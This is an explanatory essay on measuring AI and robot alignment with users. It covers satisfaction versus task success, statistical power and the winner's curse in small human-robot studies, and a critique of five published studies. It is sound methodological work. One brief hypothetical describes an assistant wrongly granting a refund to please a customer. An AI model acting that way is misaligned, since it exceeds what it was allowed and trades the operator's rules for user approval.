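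Participants earned an extra dollar for every point in their average score, so they had a reason to care about it. Yet the correlation between the score and the teamwork rating was only 0.35. Excluding a bot that moved at random, which had terrible scores and ratings, lowered the correlation to 0.20, meaning the score accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in the ratings.

People seem to have reacted to individual blunders. They could press a button whenever a move looked questionable, and 43 percent of the presses after the bot played a card were for a card it should have known it could not play. In games between bots, the two that scored best with unfamiliar partners made this mistake slightly more often than the others. People rated both of them low.

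Siu and colleagues argue that a bot's score with other bots predicts people's ratings better than its score with people does. The evidence for this is weak when the random bot is excluded. The correlation with ratings was 0.23 for scores with separately trained versions of the same bot, 0.20 for scores with people and 0.17 for scores with an exact copy. The score with a person comes from only three games (the first was a practice game) and depends on that person's skill. A good teammate can get a low score with a poor player, which weakens the correlation.

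The relationship is much stronger in *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026). Its 776 participants each talked for up to ten minutes with one of seven voice assistants. Most had a goal, such as planning a week of meals or booking a flight. Afterwards, participants rated their overall satisfaction and how effectively the assistant had helped them, each from 1 to 6. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.78.

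Several features of the study made agreement likely. In 40 percent of the conversations the assistant had to carry out actions, and a panel on the screen showed the participant which ones it had completed. Participants could earn a dollar for completing a task, out of a maximum of four dollars in total. Each person gave both ratings on the same page, so a good mood would raise both. Most importantly, "effectiveness" was the participant's own opinion. The correlation therefore shows that people are more satisfied when they think the assistant has helped them, and the student who gave 10 out of 10 to a wrong answer was satisfied for the same reason.

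Gan and colleagues also had an independent measure, the assistants' scores on 40 tests of abilities such as speech recognition and following instructions. The correlation between test scores and average satisfaction ratings was 0.85, but with only seven assistants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1. GPT-4o-audio-preview and Qwen3-Omni had the same test score, 0.575, but average ratings of 4.98 and 4.21. Tests of correctness would not detect robotic speech, the most common complaint in the study, or talking too much, an unusually frequent complaint about Qwen3-Omni.

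### Averages can agree when episodes don't

The 0.85 compares averages for whole systems, while the −0.15 in GAUGE compares single conversations. These two kinds of correlation can differ enormously.

Suppose five coffee robots deliver the cup without a spill on 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 percent of trips. The more reliable robots also move more smoothly. Users rate the smoothness and leave before they could notice a spill. The average rating rises by 0.3 points from each robot to the next, and each robot's individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. For single trips, the correlation between rating and success is only about 0.12. But if the evaluator averages 100 trips for each robot, the correlation between average rating and success rate is about 0.92, because averaging removes most of the variation between users and trips while preserving the differences between robots.

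The published studies show the same pattern. The correlations between averages in this table are calculated from the averages the papers report for each system.

| Measures compared | Single conversations | Averages for each system |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and self-rated effectiveness (Gan and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.96 (7 assistants) |
| Human panel's satisfaction and task success (Bodhwani and colleagues) | −0.15 | 0.51 (12 versions) |
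| Simulated shopper's satisfaction and task success (Bodhwani and colleagues) | No better than chance | 0.77 (25 agents) |

The 0.51 could be due to chance, since it is based on 12 versions of one assistant. The 0.77 is more reliable. It is based on ratings from a language model that read only the messages and judged how the conversation would feel to a shopper. When one conversation succeeded and another failed, the successful one had the higher rating only about half the time, and the task failed only slightly less often in conversations rated 5 or higher (32.7 percent) than overall (40.2 percent). Still, the more capable agents got higher ratings on average.

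Satisfaction could rise with success from one assistant to another but fall with success within each assistant's conversations. An assistant that wrongly grants a refund, for example, may please the customer but fail the check. Better assistants could still have higher average satisfaction if they are also more pleasant in general.

Average satisfaction can therefore help someone choose between very different assistants, but it is less reliable for close decisions. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the simulated shopper's average satisfaction was higher for the less successful one about 30 percent of the time. An average over systems also can't show whether a system understood a particular user.

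### Finding the cause

Most of these disagreements have one or more of six causes, and each calls for a different follow-up measurement.

| Cause | Example | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|
| The user can't see the outcome | She believes the browser agent has placed an order when it hasn't | Show her the outcome and ask again |
| The user values control | A joystick user is faster with more help but dislikes it | Vary control and speed separately and have her choose |
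| The system executes a correct inference badly | The robot picks the right mug and drops it | Supply the true goal and repeat the task |
| The measures cover different situations | The robot with w = 10 predicts her choices in Kitchen 1 and then works in Kitchen 2 | Take both measures in both kitchens |
| Different raters apply different standards | A panel rates the tone, the customer wants her refund and the checker follows the original task | Have the person served rate the same episode, and score it against what she asked for |
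| The measures average over different things | Satisfaction tracks success across assistants but not across conversations | Calculate the correlation both within and between systems |

Comparing correlations within and between systems takes almost no work if the evaluator has kept the individual ratings, so it makes sense to start there. Showing users the outcome is also easy, although it may draw their attention to a detail they don't care about. Asking them again after they have had the result for a few days would help.

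The causes of a disagreement between measures often occur together. The people who disliked the policy system had less control, but the robot also moved in ways they didn't expect. One of them disliked it at first and came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. To separate control from surprise, an evaluator could have the robot announce its next movement, which would make it more predictable without giving the user more control. Repeated sessions would show whether the dislike fades with practice.

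If a user still wants control after all this, her low rating is not an error in the measurement. Control is something she wants, and the system's reward function has no feature for it. Suppose a grasp takes 20 seconds with blend, and the robot is in charge for 5 of them. With the policy system it takes 15 seconds, and the robot is in charge for 12. Let v be the number of seconds she would wait to avoid one second of the robot being in charge:

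cost = total seconds + v × seconds with the robot in charge

The penalty is 20 + 5v with blend and 15 + 12v with the policy system, so she is better off with blend if v is above 5/7 (about 0.71). Above that value, a robot that minimises only time will get the better task score but make the wrong choice for her. An evaluator can estimate v the same way as w, by offering her choices between grasps that differ in both speed and control.

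## What a study with ten or twenty participants can show

Losey and colleagues' first study of pushes on a robot arm had ten participants, and so did Yang and colleagues' comparison of typed remarks with choices. Newer studies are often about the same size. In *MILE* (2025), ten people took over from a robot when they thought it needed help. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), 15 people corrected robots, and in *BlenDAgger* (2026), 14 compared two ways of correcting a robot.

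A study with ten or twenty participants can reveal large differences between systems. It usually misses moderate ones, and when it does detect one, it overestimates the difference.

### Significance, effect size and power

Suppose ten people each use two coffee robots that learn in different ways, and rate each robot from 1 to 7. Everyone uses both, so this is a within-subject design, and the evaluator can subtract one rating from the other to get a difference for each person. The effect size is

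d = mean difference / standard deviation of the differences

If the new robot's ratings average half a point higher and the differences have a standard deviation of one point, d is 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. The University of Chicago's *How Many Participants Should I Recruit*, a guide for robot researchers, advises assuming a medium effect when no earlier study offers an estimate.

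A significance test gives the probability, p, of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the robots were really equal. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so when there is no real difference, they will still get a significant result 5 percent of the time. Power is the probability of a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. The usual target is 80 percent (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022, *Have I Got the Power*).

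The standard test for paired ratings multiplies the observed d by the square root of the number of people. With ten people, the result has to be at least 2.262 to be statistically significant, so the observed d has to be at least 2.262 / √10, or 0.72. If the true d is 0.5, only 29 percent of studies this size will reach that threshold.

| Participants | Smallest significant d | Power if the true d is 0.5 | Power if the true d is 1 |
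|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 29% | 80% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 56% | 99% |
| 34 | 0.35 | 81% | Over 99% |

A small effect of 0.2 would take 199 people to detect with 80 percent power.

If each person uses only one robot, the evaluator needs many more people, because generous and strict raters no longer cancel themselves out. Bartlett and colleagues give the figures for d = 0.5: 64 people in each of two groups for 80 percent power, while 30 in each give about 47.5 percent. (In this design, d divides by the standard deviation of the ratings instead of the differences. The two versions of d are equal if each person's two ratings correlate at 0.5.)

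### Why significant results exaggerate

If the true d in the ten-person study is 0.5, no significant result can be accurate. The observed d must be at least 0.72 to reach significance, which overstates the true value by 43 percent, and significant results average about 1.0, twice the true value. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead*, call this the "winner's curse". It would do little harm if researchers published everything, since the nonsignificant results would balance the exaggerated ones, but significant results are easier to publish.

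The exaggeration also affects the next study. A researcher who reads that d was 1.0 will calculate that ten people are enough for 80 percent power, but her study will have only 29 percent power for the true effect.

Bartlett and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that an underpowered study has a higher chance of reaching significance. Its chance is lower if there is a real difference, and the same 5 percent if there isn't. But a larger share of the significant results from underpowered studies are false. Suppose one new method in five is a real improvement, with d = 0.5, and the others make no difference. Out of 1,000 ten-person studies, about 59 would detect a real improvement and 40 would find a difference that doesn't exist, so about 41 percent of the significant results would be false. With 34 people in each study, the share would be 20 percent.

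### Several questions, several chances

Evaluators seldom ask only one question. After teaching the spoon robot by both methods, participants in the study by Yang and colleagues answered five. A researcher who tested five independent questions at the 0.05 level would have a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

of at least one false positive, even if the two methods were identical. Leichtmann and colleagues use the same calculation to show how someone could make almost any new robot feature look beneficial. Answers to related questions usually move together, which brings the figure down, but it stays above 5 percent unless they move together perfectly.

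The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Five tests at 0.01 each keep the overall risk of a false positive at or below 5 percent. But a study with ten people would then need an observed d of at least 1.03 to reach significance, and its power to detect a true d of 0.5 would fall to about 10 percent. Because small studies already have little power, it is better to choose one main measure before collecting data and treat results on the others as suggestions for later studies.

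Averaging related items into one scale also reduces the number of tests. *BlenDAgger* has four scales, which would give a 19 percent risk of at least one false positive if the tests were independent. On three of the scales, the items were fairly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.77 and 0.83. On the fourth, about whether the robot helped people provide corrections, alpha was only 0.48. Averaging weakly correlated items gives a noisy score, which lowers d and therefore power.

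Researchers can also increase the chance of a false positive by dropping a participant, examining a subgroup or adding a control variable after seeing the results. Leichtmann and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data. They found that preregistration was still rare in human-robot interaction research but increasing.

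### How common small samples are

Leichtmann and colleagues gathered sample sizes from earlier reviews of robot studies. The median was 37 participants for studies of personal space, 29 for children's trust in robots, 22 for robots at work and 21 for the "uncanny valley", the unease people can feel at robots that look almost human. About three quarters of the studies of robot-assisted cognitive training had fewer than 20 participants. Some of these studies split their participants into groups, and a study with 11 people in each of two groups has only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.5.

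Few researchers report checking whether their sample was large enough to detect the effect they were studying. Bartlett and colleagues found a power analysis in five of 68 experimental papers from two robotics conferences in 2019 and 2020. Three of the five teams did the analysis before collecting data, and two of those three recruited more people than they needed.

*Small, Medium, Large* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract effect sizes from 599 papers published between 2019 and 2023 at CHI, the main conference in the neighbouring field of human-computer interaction. The median sample for within-subject designs was 28.5, and 21.5 in virtual reality research. The typical within-subject effect was 0.52, close to the one in the coffee example, although the true figure is probably lower because published effects tend to be inflated. Smaller studies tended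 to report larger effects (r = −0.24), which could be because they exaggerate effects or because researchers sensibly recruit fewer people when they expect a large effect. The paper also cites an earlier count in which 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers used a power analysis.

Most articles published from 2020 to 2024 in *Human Factors*, a journal about how people work with technology, did not mention practices such as explaining how the researchers chose the sample size, according to *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)* (Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues, 2025). In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) describes reading hundreds of experiments on how people use AI advice and finding that most were underpowered and fewer than 10 percent had open data. This is one practitioner's impression, but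 it is consistent with the counts from *Human Factors*.

A power analysis is only as reliable as the effect size it assumes. In *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026), researchers testing a robot guide dog assumed a large effect, calculated that they needed 12 people and raised this to 15 because their statistical tests were less powerful than the standard ones. With a medium effect and the usual default settings, they would have started from about 28 instead of 12. Readers often can't check such calculations. *An evaluation of reproducibility and errors in published sample size calculations* (2024) examined 95 that used the popular program G*Power, and 71 were too unclear to tell whether they contained an error.

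### Repeating robot studies with more people

The most direct way to test a small study is to repeat it with a larger sample. Leichtmann and colleagues describe how Ullman's team came to doubt one of its own robot studies, which had 42 participants. Ullman's team repeated the study with the same robot and 200 people, with a different robot and 140 people, and online with 396 people. None of the three reproduced most of the original results, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive.

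Some failed replications are weaker evidence against the original result. One team used a virtual-reality robot and 38 people and did not find the original result, but Leichtmann and colleagues point out that a study that small would probably have missed a real effect too.

Other results have been partly replicated. Riek, Gunes and colleagues describe the papers in a new reproducibility track at a 2020 robotics conference. One team tested people in three countries with a robot partner and again found the joint Simon effect, a reaction-time effect that appears when people share a task. It did not find that the effect grew when the robot seemed more like an agent. Another team found that a robot seemed more socially present when it coordinated its gaze with people, but only to adults watching online and not to children who interacted with it.

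*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) partly replicated an earlier study and generally found smaller effects, as one would expect from the winner's curse. But people had more experience with chatbots by then, so their reactions may really have changed.

There are too few replications to estimate what share of findings in human-robot interaction would replicate. The 2025 IEEE RO-MAN workshop *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* aims to increase the number through a "Many Robots" project, in which several laboratories would repeat important studies using real robots and broad samples of people.

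### When there is no significant difference

Suppose ten people rate the new coffee robot 0.1 points higher than the old one on average, and the standard deviation of the differences is 1. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.62 to 0.82, so the old robot could be better by more than half a point, or the new one by more than three quarters of a point. The difference is far from significant, but this doesn't show that the two methods learn equally well.

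To show that two methods are about equally good, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. She chooses a margin, the largest difference she considers unimportant, and tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. With the usual 5 percent threshold, the methods count as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. Lakens (2023), in *Sample Size Justification*, similarly describes a power analysis done before a study as planning for data that can reject certain effect sizes.

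With ten people and a standard deviation of 1, that interval extends 0.58 points on either side of the observed difference. If the margin is half a point, the robots will fail the test even if their average ratings are identical. A study with about 36 people would have an 80 percent chance of passing if the robots were equal. Halving the margin to a quarter of a point would raise the number of people needed to about 140.

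The margin should be in units that matter to the user. For the coffee robot, an evaluator might decide that a difference of 0.25 in average regret is too small to care about. Passing would still show only that the methods were similar on that measure. In Kitchens 1 and 2, the robots with w = 1.9 and w = 10 have the same average regret, 0.5, although one gives the laptop too little weight and the other too much.

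A single study can also have high power for one measure and low power for another. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) defined a range of differences small enough to ignore and estimated how often its experiments would find an effect clearly above that range. The estimate was 41 percent for one measure in an experiment with 25 participants, and 90.3 percent in a follow-up experiment for how efficient people thought a difficult interaction was. The paper calculated these figures from the experiments' results, so an exaggerated effect would also have exaggerated the power.

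### A hundred people and no shared favourite

A null result is more informative when the researchers planned for it. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions*, studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend, which includes inferring their preferences. They tested four methods meant to improve it in language models. One prompt tells the model to anticipate the user's needs, and another tells it to consider the user's perspective. The other two methods train the model further, one on worked examples and one by reinforcement learning. They applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B, and all except reinforcement learning to GPT-4o.

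The methods mostly raised scores on tests in which a model reads a story and answers questions about the characters' beliefs. In simulated conversations, they did not significantly improve results in mathematics, coding or document editing. They helped more with emotional problems, where each of the two prompts raised GPT-4o's average score on one benchmark from 7.37 to 7.58, a statistically significant gain.

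Gong and colleagues recruited 100 people, 50 for GPT-4o and 50 for Llama. Each person chose a problem such as a breakup or poor sleep, discussed it for three rounds, and in each round ranked anonymous replies from the original model and its modified versions. The researchers measured agreement between people's rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 when everyone gives the same ranking. They calculated in advance that detecting weak agreement (W = 0.10) with 80 percent power would take 37 people for GPT-4o and 30 for Llama. With 50 in each group, their power was above 90 percent.

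They found W = 0.0152 for GPT-4o (p = 0.52) and 0.00394 for Llama (p = 0.94). If 50 people ranked the replies at random, W would average 0.02, so there was no sign of a shared preference for any version. With ten people per group, they would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a shared preference of the size they were looking for, so the same result would have shown very little. With 50, it is good evidence against a preference that large. Ruling out weaker preferences would require an equivalence test and probably more people.

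However, W measures agreement between people, so each participant could have had a strong favourite as long as the favourites differed. The comments suggest that this happened to some extent, since some people wanted empathy before advice and others wanted a short list of things to do. Gong and colleagues consider both this explanation and the possibility that the improvements were too small to notice. They could distinguish the two by checking whether each participant kept choosing the same version across rounds.

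Their breakdown by problem is much weaker evidence. It lists a best version for each problem and suggests that different methods suit different needs. The unmodified GPT-4o came first for breakups, but its average there is based on only 12 rankings. The counts add up to about three per participant, so those 12 probably came from four people. With six problems and two models, the table would have 12 winners even if all versions were equally good.

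### When a small study is enough

A study with ten people has 80 percent power if the true d is 1, and some differences between systems are that large. The grasping study by Javdani and colleagues, for example, showed which system was faster with ten people. In *Vid2Real HRI* (2024), researchers first used online videos to test whether people would help a robot that asked politely with words and body language. The effect on how socially intelligent the robot seemed was so large that 22 people would give 95 percent power, even with different people in each condition. A real-world study with 26 people then reproduced the effect. Estimating an effect in a large, cheap study first is a good way to justify a small, expensive one, though it may not work for robots that people have to touch.

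Some populations are also small. If an evaluator can test nearly everyone who uses a particular feeding robot, she has little need to generalise beyond them. Lakens accepts limited resources as a reason for a sample size. Bartlett and colleagues would allow an underpowered study when researchers can't find enough people, for example among the very old, provided they report the power and moderate their claims. They add that it may be unfair to ask vulnerable people to take part in a study from which little is likely to be learned.

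Riek and colleagues complain of a "sample size bias" among reviewers who dismiss any study with fewer than some fixed number of participants. They have a point, because exploratory design work may have no hypothesis to test, and one person's complaint can reveal a feature the robot lacks. But if a study compares average ratings from ten people, having a good reason to recruit so few doesn't narrow the confidence interval or increase the statistical power.

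### More trials or more people

Robotics researchers often make up for a small sample by having each person do the task several times. This works well against noise within a person, such as a clumsy push or a moment's inattention. In *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (2025), researchers planned five measurements per person and calculated that 21 people would be enough to detect a medium effect, assuming each person's measurements correlated at 0.5. With a correlation of 0.2, they would need about 32.

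Repeated trials can't remove real differences between people. Suppose the new coffee robot improves ratings by 0.8 points on average, but the improvement varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1. Each comparison of one trip with each robot also has random noise with a standard deviation of 2. With n people and k comparisons each, the standard error of the average improvement is

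√((1² + 2²/k) / n)

More comparisons shrink only the second term, whereas more people shrink both.

| Comparisons per person | Power with 10 people | Power with 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% |
| 4 | 36% | 67% |
| 16 | 52% | 86% |
| Unlimited | 62% | 92% |

Twenty people who make four comparisons each give more power than ten people who make any number.

The analysis also has to account for which participant each trial came from. Ten people with 16 comparisons each produce 160 numbers, but numbers from the same person are not independent. If the new robot made no difference on average and people varied as before, an evaluator who treated all 160 as independent would get a significant result about a third of the time instead of 5 percent.

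To find out whether a robot has learned one user's preference, an evaluator should test it on many of that user's choices, and adding other users won't help. Doing this for each of ten users gives ten reliable answers, but how often the method would fail for other people is much less certain. If the method worked for all ten, and they were a random sample of users, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate would still be 26 percent. If it worked for all of 20 users, the limit would be 14 percent.

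## From a user study to a claim that a robot is aligned

*A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction* (Hoffman and Zhao, 2020) describes a hypothetical roboticist who has built a robot that walks alongside people. The roboticist shows a video of it to five students in the campus cafeteria. Four say they would trust it to be safe, so the roboticist concludes that it does well on safety and trust.

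Published studies are more careful, but they can invite a similar inference: these participants, in this task, preferred this robot or did better with it, so it has learned what users want. The conclusion follows only if all of these premises are true:

1. The difference is not due to chance.
2. The alternative that the robot beat was a reasonable one.
3. The measure reflects what the robot learned about people, and not only its speed or manner.
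4. The participants were pursuing their own wishes.
5. The robot could represent the wishes that mattered to them.
6. They would want the same from a real robot in daily life.
7. The robot's future users want what the participants wanted.

More participants of the same kind help only with the first premise. Suppose students rate a new feeding robot half a point higher than the old one on average, while people who can't feed themselves rate it slightly lower. If the differences between each student's two ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.7 points either side of the average with ten students and 0.06 points with 1,000. The larger study measures the students' preference more precisely, but its result is no closer to the preference of the people who need the robot.

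Hoffman and Zhao call the third premise construct validity, which means that a measure captures what it is said to measure. The last two premises concern external validity (whether a finding holds for other people, places and times) and ecological validity (whether it holds in real life).

### Five studies

In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020) had ten students use a joystick to make a robot arm cut, stab and scoop food. From 20 minutes of demonstrations, the system learned what each joystick movement should do at each stage of the task. It also guided the arm towards the plate the person seemed to want.

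In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) let 25 people search a library of videos, sounds and head movements to design signals for a small robot that finds lost objects. A neural network learned features from the behaviours people tried out and the ones they ignored. The researchers then tested whether these features helped predict how 42 other people ranked the robot's behaviours.

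The robots in the other three studies move past people, help in a kitchen and lay a table. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025) asked 31 people to choose between robot paths in virtual reality (VR) and on a flat screen. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) had ten adults with paralysis comment on videos of a kitchen robot, and used language models to turn the comments into rules for the robot. Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup.

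| Study | Sample | Source of the preference | Measures | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 10 able-bodied students | Researchers' instructions | Time, distance to a plate, direction of the fork, ratings | Students finished prescribed eating tasks faster with the new controls |
| Dennler and colleagues | 42 people from a student population | Own taste | Prediction of held-out rankings, cosine with the favourite | Features learned from some students' searches often helped predict other students' rankings |
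| De Heuvel and colleagues | 31 people, average age 24.6 | Own taste | Agreement between interfaces, ratings, simulated paths | People liked VR better, and often changed their choice when they saw the same paths in another interface |
| Shankar and colleagues | 10 adults with paralysis | Own wishes about three settings | Time, workload, ratings by users and therapists | Commenting was less work than a long series of comparisons, and users approved of the resulting rules |
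| Mirenzi and Admoni | 101 people online | A picture of the correct arrangement | Cosine, regret | Corrective statements from the robot slightly improved how well it learned a known target |

None of these claims is that a robot has learned what its users want.

### Carrying out somebody else's wishes

In the eating study, Jeon and colleagues prescribed every step. For dessert, participants had to stab a marshmallow, scoop it through icing, dip it in rice and put it on their plate, whether or not they liked icing. But the researchers call stabbing and scooping "preferences", and they scored how closely the fork's direction matched the "true" direction for each.

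With the new system, participants turned the fork to scoop when the task required it, whereas with ordinary joystick control plus assistance they kept it in a stabbing position throughout. This is useful, but the robot estimated only which plate the person was heading for. The person controlled the fork, and the robot did not infer that anybody wanted to scoop. The score for reaching the right plate was also lenient, because it measured the distance to the nearest plate, so an arm that hovered over the wrong plate would have scored perfectly. Jeon and colleagues describe both scores as proxies.

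In the table-laying study, a picture showed participants the correct arrangement. With 101 people, Mirenzi and Admoni could detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations or less, which they call small. But more participants would only have shown more precisely how well people can pass on the contents of a picture. The same limit applies to the studies of pushes on a robot arm and to CRED, because they also told people what to prefer.

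Dennler and colleagues chose signals partly to avoid this problem. There is no correct sound for a robot to make when it finds a stapler, so experimenters don't have to "engineer" people's answers by telling them what to like. To establish each person's preference, they had the person rank behaviours in groups of five, then rank the winners against one another, and treated the overall winner as the person's true favourite.

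This is a sensible compromise, but the favourite was only the best of about 40 behaviours, and the library's videos alone numbered 5,192. The rankings that produced the favourite also contributed to the estimate compared with it, so the cosine is not a held-out test. The prediction scores are better evidence because they come from withheld rankings.

Evaluators could often combine the two approaches. In the table-laying study, each participant could have laid the table the way she likes it before the teaching began. The researchers could then have scored the robot against her arrangement.

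### Wishes the robot has no way to represent

In the table-laying study, the reward function adds up separate scores for the positions of the fork, the knife and the cup relative to the plate. It can represent "the cup goes behind the plate", but not "keep the cup away from the knife, wherever the knife is", because no feature relates the cup to the knife. The researchers also chose the target, so participants had no chance to pursue a preference like the second one. Mirenzi and Admoni list the hand-designed features as a limitation, along with the assumption that the person and the robot share them.

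The participants with paralysis could say anything, and their comments ran from 4 to 226 words. However, the system could adjust only the robot's speed, how often it announced what it was doing and how far it stayed from the user, so it could not make the gripper quieter if someone complained about the noise. Researchers could make more use of free comments by reporting how many remarks the system could not act on.

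Learning features from people's own searches reduces the designers' influence but doesn't remove it, because people can only search the library they are given, and the features may miss a concern that none of the first 25 people had. The learned features also didn't always help. For head movements, features from an untrained neural network with random settings predicted held-out rankings as well as the best learned features did. Dennler and colleagues deserve credit for including this baseline, because without it the learned features would have looked more useful than they were.

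### Beating a weak alternative

Hoffman and Zhao warn against "strawman" baselines, and the baseline in the study with paralysed users is close to one. Shankar and colleagues compared spoken or typed comments with a method that asks about every pair of settings, which would have taken 153 comparisons. They stopped the comparisons after 30 minutes, when participants had completed 41 on average. Commenting took a little over six minutes, but almost any method would be less tiring than half an hour of comparisons.

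A questionnaire was a stronger competitor. It took about four minutes, and participants reported slightly less effort and frustration with it than with commenting, but more mental and physical demand. Shankar and colleagues attribute the difference in effort and frustration to one exhausted participant who had just finished the comparisons. Without this person, commenting does better on those two measures as well. Since one participant in ten can reverse the result, the study can't show which method is less work. Shankar and colleagues also argue that somebody has to write a new questionnaire for every new robot or situation. This is a reasonable point in favour of comments, but the study didn't test it.

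They dismiss methods that select only the most informative comparisons, because these still require too much effort from people with severe impairments. That may be right, but CRED needed only six questions per task, and a method like it would have been a fairer baseline.

The eating study has a better design. Participants used ordinary and learned controls, each with and without assistance, so Jeon and colleagues could see what each part contributed. Participants were fastest with learned controls and assistance together. But the learned controls had an advantage, because the demonstrations included the same plates and the same cutting, stabbing and scooping that participants later did. A dish that needed a different movement would have been a harder test.

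Even a fair comparison of effort doesn't show that the inference was right. Shankar and colleagues asked participants to rate the rules derived from their own comments, and most thought the settings were appropriate. Three occupational therapists also judged that the rules matched what users had said. But each setting had only a few levels, such as low, medium and high speed, and a cautious set of rules might have satisfied nearly everyone. The researchers could have tested for this by showing participants two unlabelled sets of rules, their own and another participant's. If participants approved of both equally, their approval would not be evidence that the system had understood them individually.

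Shankar and colleagues do not claim that their rules are better than those from the other methods, and they list the missing comparison among their limitations.

### Students, short sessions and videos

Baxter, Kennedy and colleagues, in *From Characterising Three Years of HRI to Methodology and Reporting Recommendations*, reviewed 96 studies from the main conference on human-robot interaction from 2013 to 2015. Only five had more than one session with the robot, and about three quarters took place in a laboratory. The paper's yearly counts add up to 45 studies with university samples, though it gives the total as 39. These figures are more than ten years old, but none of the five newer studies followed people's use of a robot over days or weeks.

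In the eating study, participants practised for up to five minutes with each set of controls. Jeon and colleagues point out that these participants were able-bodied, and that people who use such a robot every day would have far more experience, which could favour whichever controls they already know. Jeon and colleagues also expect the people who need the robot to move the joystick less precisely.

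Their simulations give some idea of how imprecise movements might change the benefit of assistance. Fairly accurate simulated users (β = 1,000) took 30 percent longer to grasp a cup without assistance than with it, and less accurate ones (β = 75) took 45 percent longer. So assistance might help disabled users more than it helped the students. But the simulated users make random errors according to a formula, and a tremor or a weak grip may not produce the same kind of errors. The simulations also measure speed, not how users feel about control, and an able-bodied student may not care about control over a fork in the same way as someone who depends on the robot.

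Shankar and colleagues recruited the people their robot is for, which is harder and more valuable than recruiting additional students. But all ten participants could speak or type, and the researchers say their results may not extend to people who rely on other ways of communicating.

The participants watched recordings in which an operator controlled the robot's arm, and nobody saw the robot follow the final rules. Shankar and colleagues defend the use of recordings by citing research in which people formed similar opinions of a robot whether they watched it do simple tasks on video or met it in person. But Hoffman and Zhao suggest that the lack of real interaction may be the biggest problem with online studies. Their caution seems justified here, because two of the three settings were the robot's speed and how close it comes. Somebody in a wheelchair may feel differently about both when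 the robot is driving towards her.

### Does the interface change the preference?

De Heuvel and colleagues tested whether the way people see a robot changes which path they choose for it. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs of simulated robot paths in VR, in a video from above, and in a video from the viewpoint of a person standing in the scene. Participants felt more confident in their VR judgements, and about 80 percent ranked VR as the most useful interface.

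| Interfaces | Share of pairs with the same choice |
|---|---|
| VR and view from above | 69.2% |
| VR and first-person video | 68.6% |
| View from above and first-person video | 67.0% |

De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the interface. But they never showed a pair twice in the same interface, so we don't know how often people would have changed their answers even if the interface had stayed the same. If the interface had no effect and people picked their usual path 80 percent of the time, two answers to the same question would match 68 percent of the time, by the same calculation as for the noise ceiling. The study found almost exactly that rate.

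The figures are also compatible with a large effect. If people pick their usual path 90 percent of the time, two answers to the same pair in one interface should match 82 percent of the time. A fall to 68 percent between interfaces would mean that the change of interface had reversed the usual choice for about 22 percent of the pairs. Repeating some of the pairs in the same interface would have distinguished the two explanations.

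De Heuvel and colleagues also report that participants varied considerably, with standard deviations between 9.6 and 14.2 points. With only 25 pairs per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about nine points. The lowest figure, 9.6 for VR and the view from above, is therefore little evidence that some people were more affected than others.

The direction of the changes is better evidence. When participants' choices differed between interfaces, the paths they chose on the flat screen tended to be shorter and more direct, and sometimes passed closer to the person. Random slips shouldn't favour one kind of path, unless people were also more careless in one interface. De Heuvel and colleagues ran no significance tests on these differences, explaining that they hadn't controlled how the two paths in a pair differed.

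For each interface, the researchers then trained a robot policy on all participants' choices. On average, the VR policy's closest approach to the person was 1.33 metres, compared with 1.20 for the view from above and 1.28 for first-person video. They treat this as evidence that the interface affects the robot's eventual behaviour. However, the first-person policy took the longest paths, averaging 5.4 metres against 4.9 for VR, even though participants had leaned towards shorter paths on the flat screen. The paper describes only one policy per interface, so some of these differences may come from randomness in training. Training several policies on the same choices would show how much.

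The interface may well change what people choose, particularly about distance, but this study doesn't establish that. It also couldn't show which interface better reflects what people would choose around a real robot, because it didn't use one. VR is probably closer to that experience than a small video, but people in VR also know that the robot can't hurt them.

### Fischer's objection

If laboratory studies have these problems, making them bigger may be the wrong priority. Fischer (2020) argues this in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, a reply to Hoffman and Zhao's primer, which uses an example with 64 participants per condition. Many workplaces don't have 64 employees, school classes have 20 to 30 children, and care homes have small units. If the field insists on such numbers, researchers will work in laboratories, with volunteers who like new technology and have set aside an hour to interact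 with a robot.

Fischer also doubts that replication should come first. Results depend so much on the people, the task and the setting that many controlled studies probably wouldn't replicate elsewhere. Testing one robot behaviour at a time also misses how a person and a robot adjust to each other. She compares such tests to finding a protein that blocks a virus in a dish, which is worth knowing but far from a cure.

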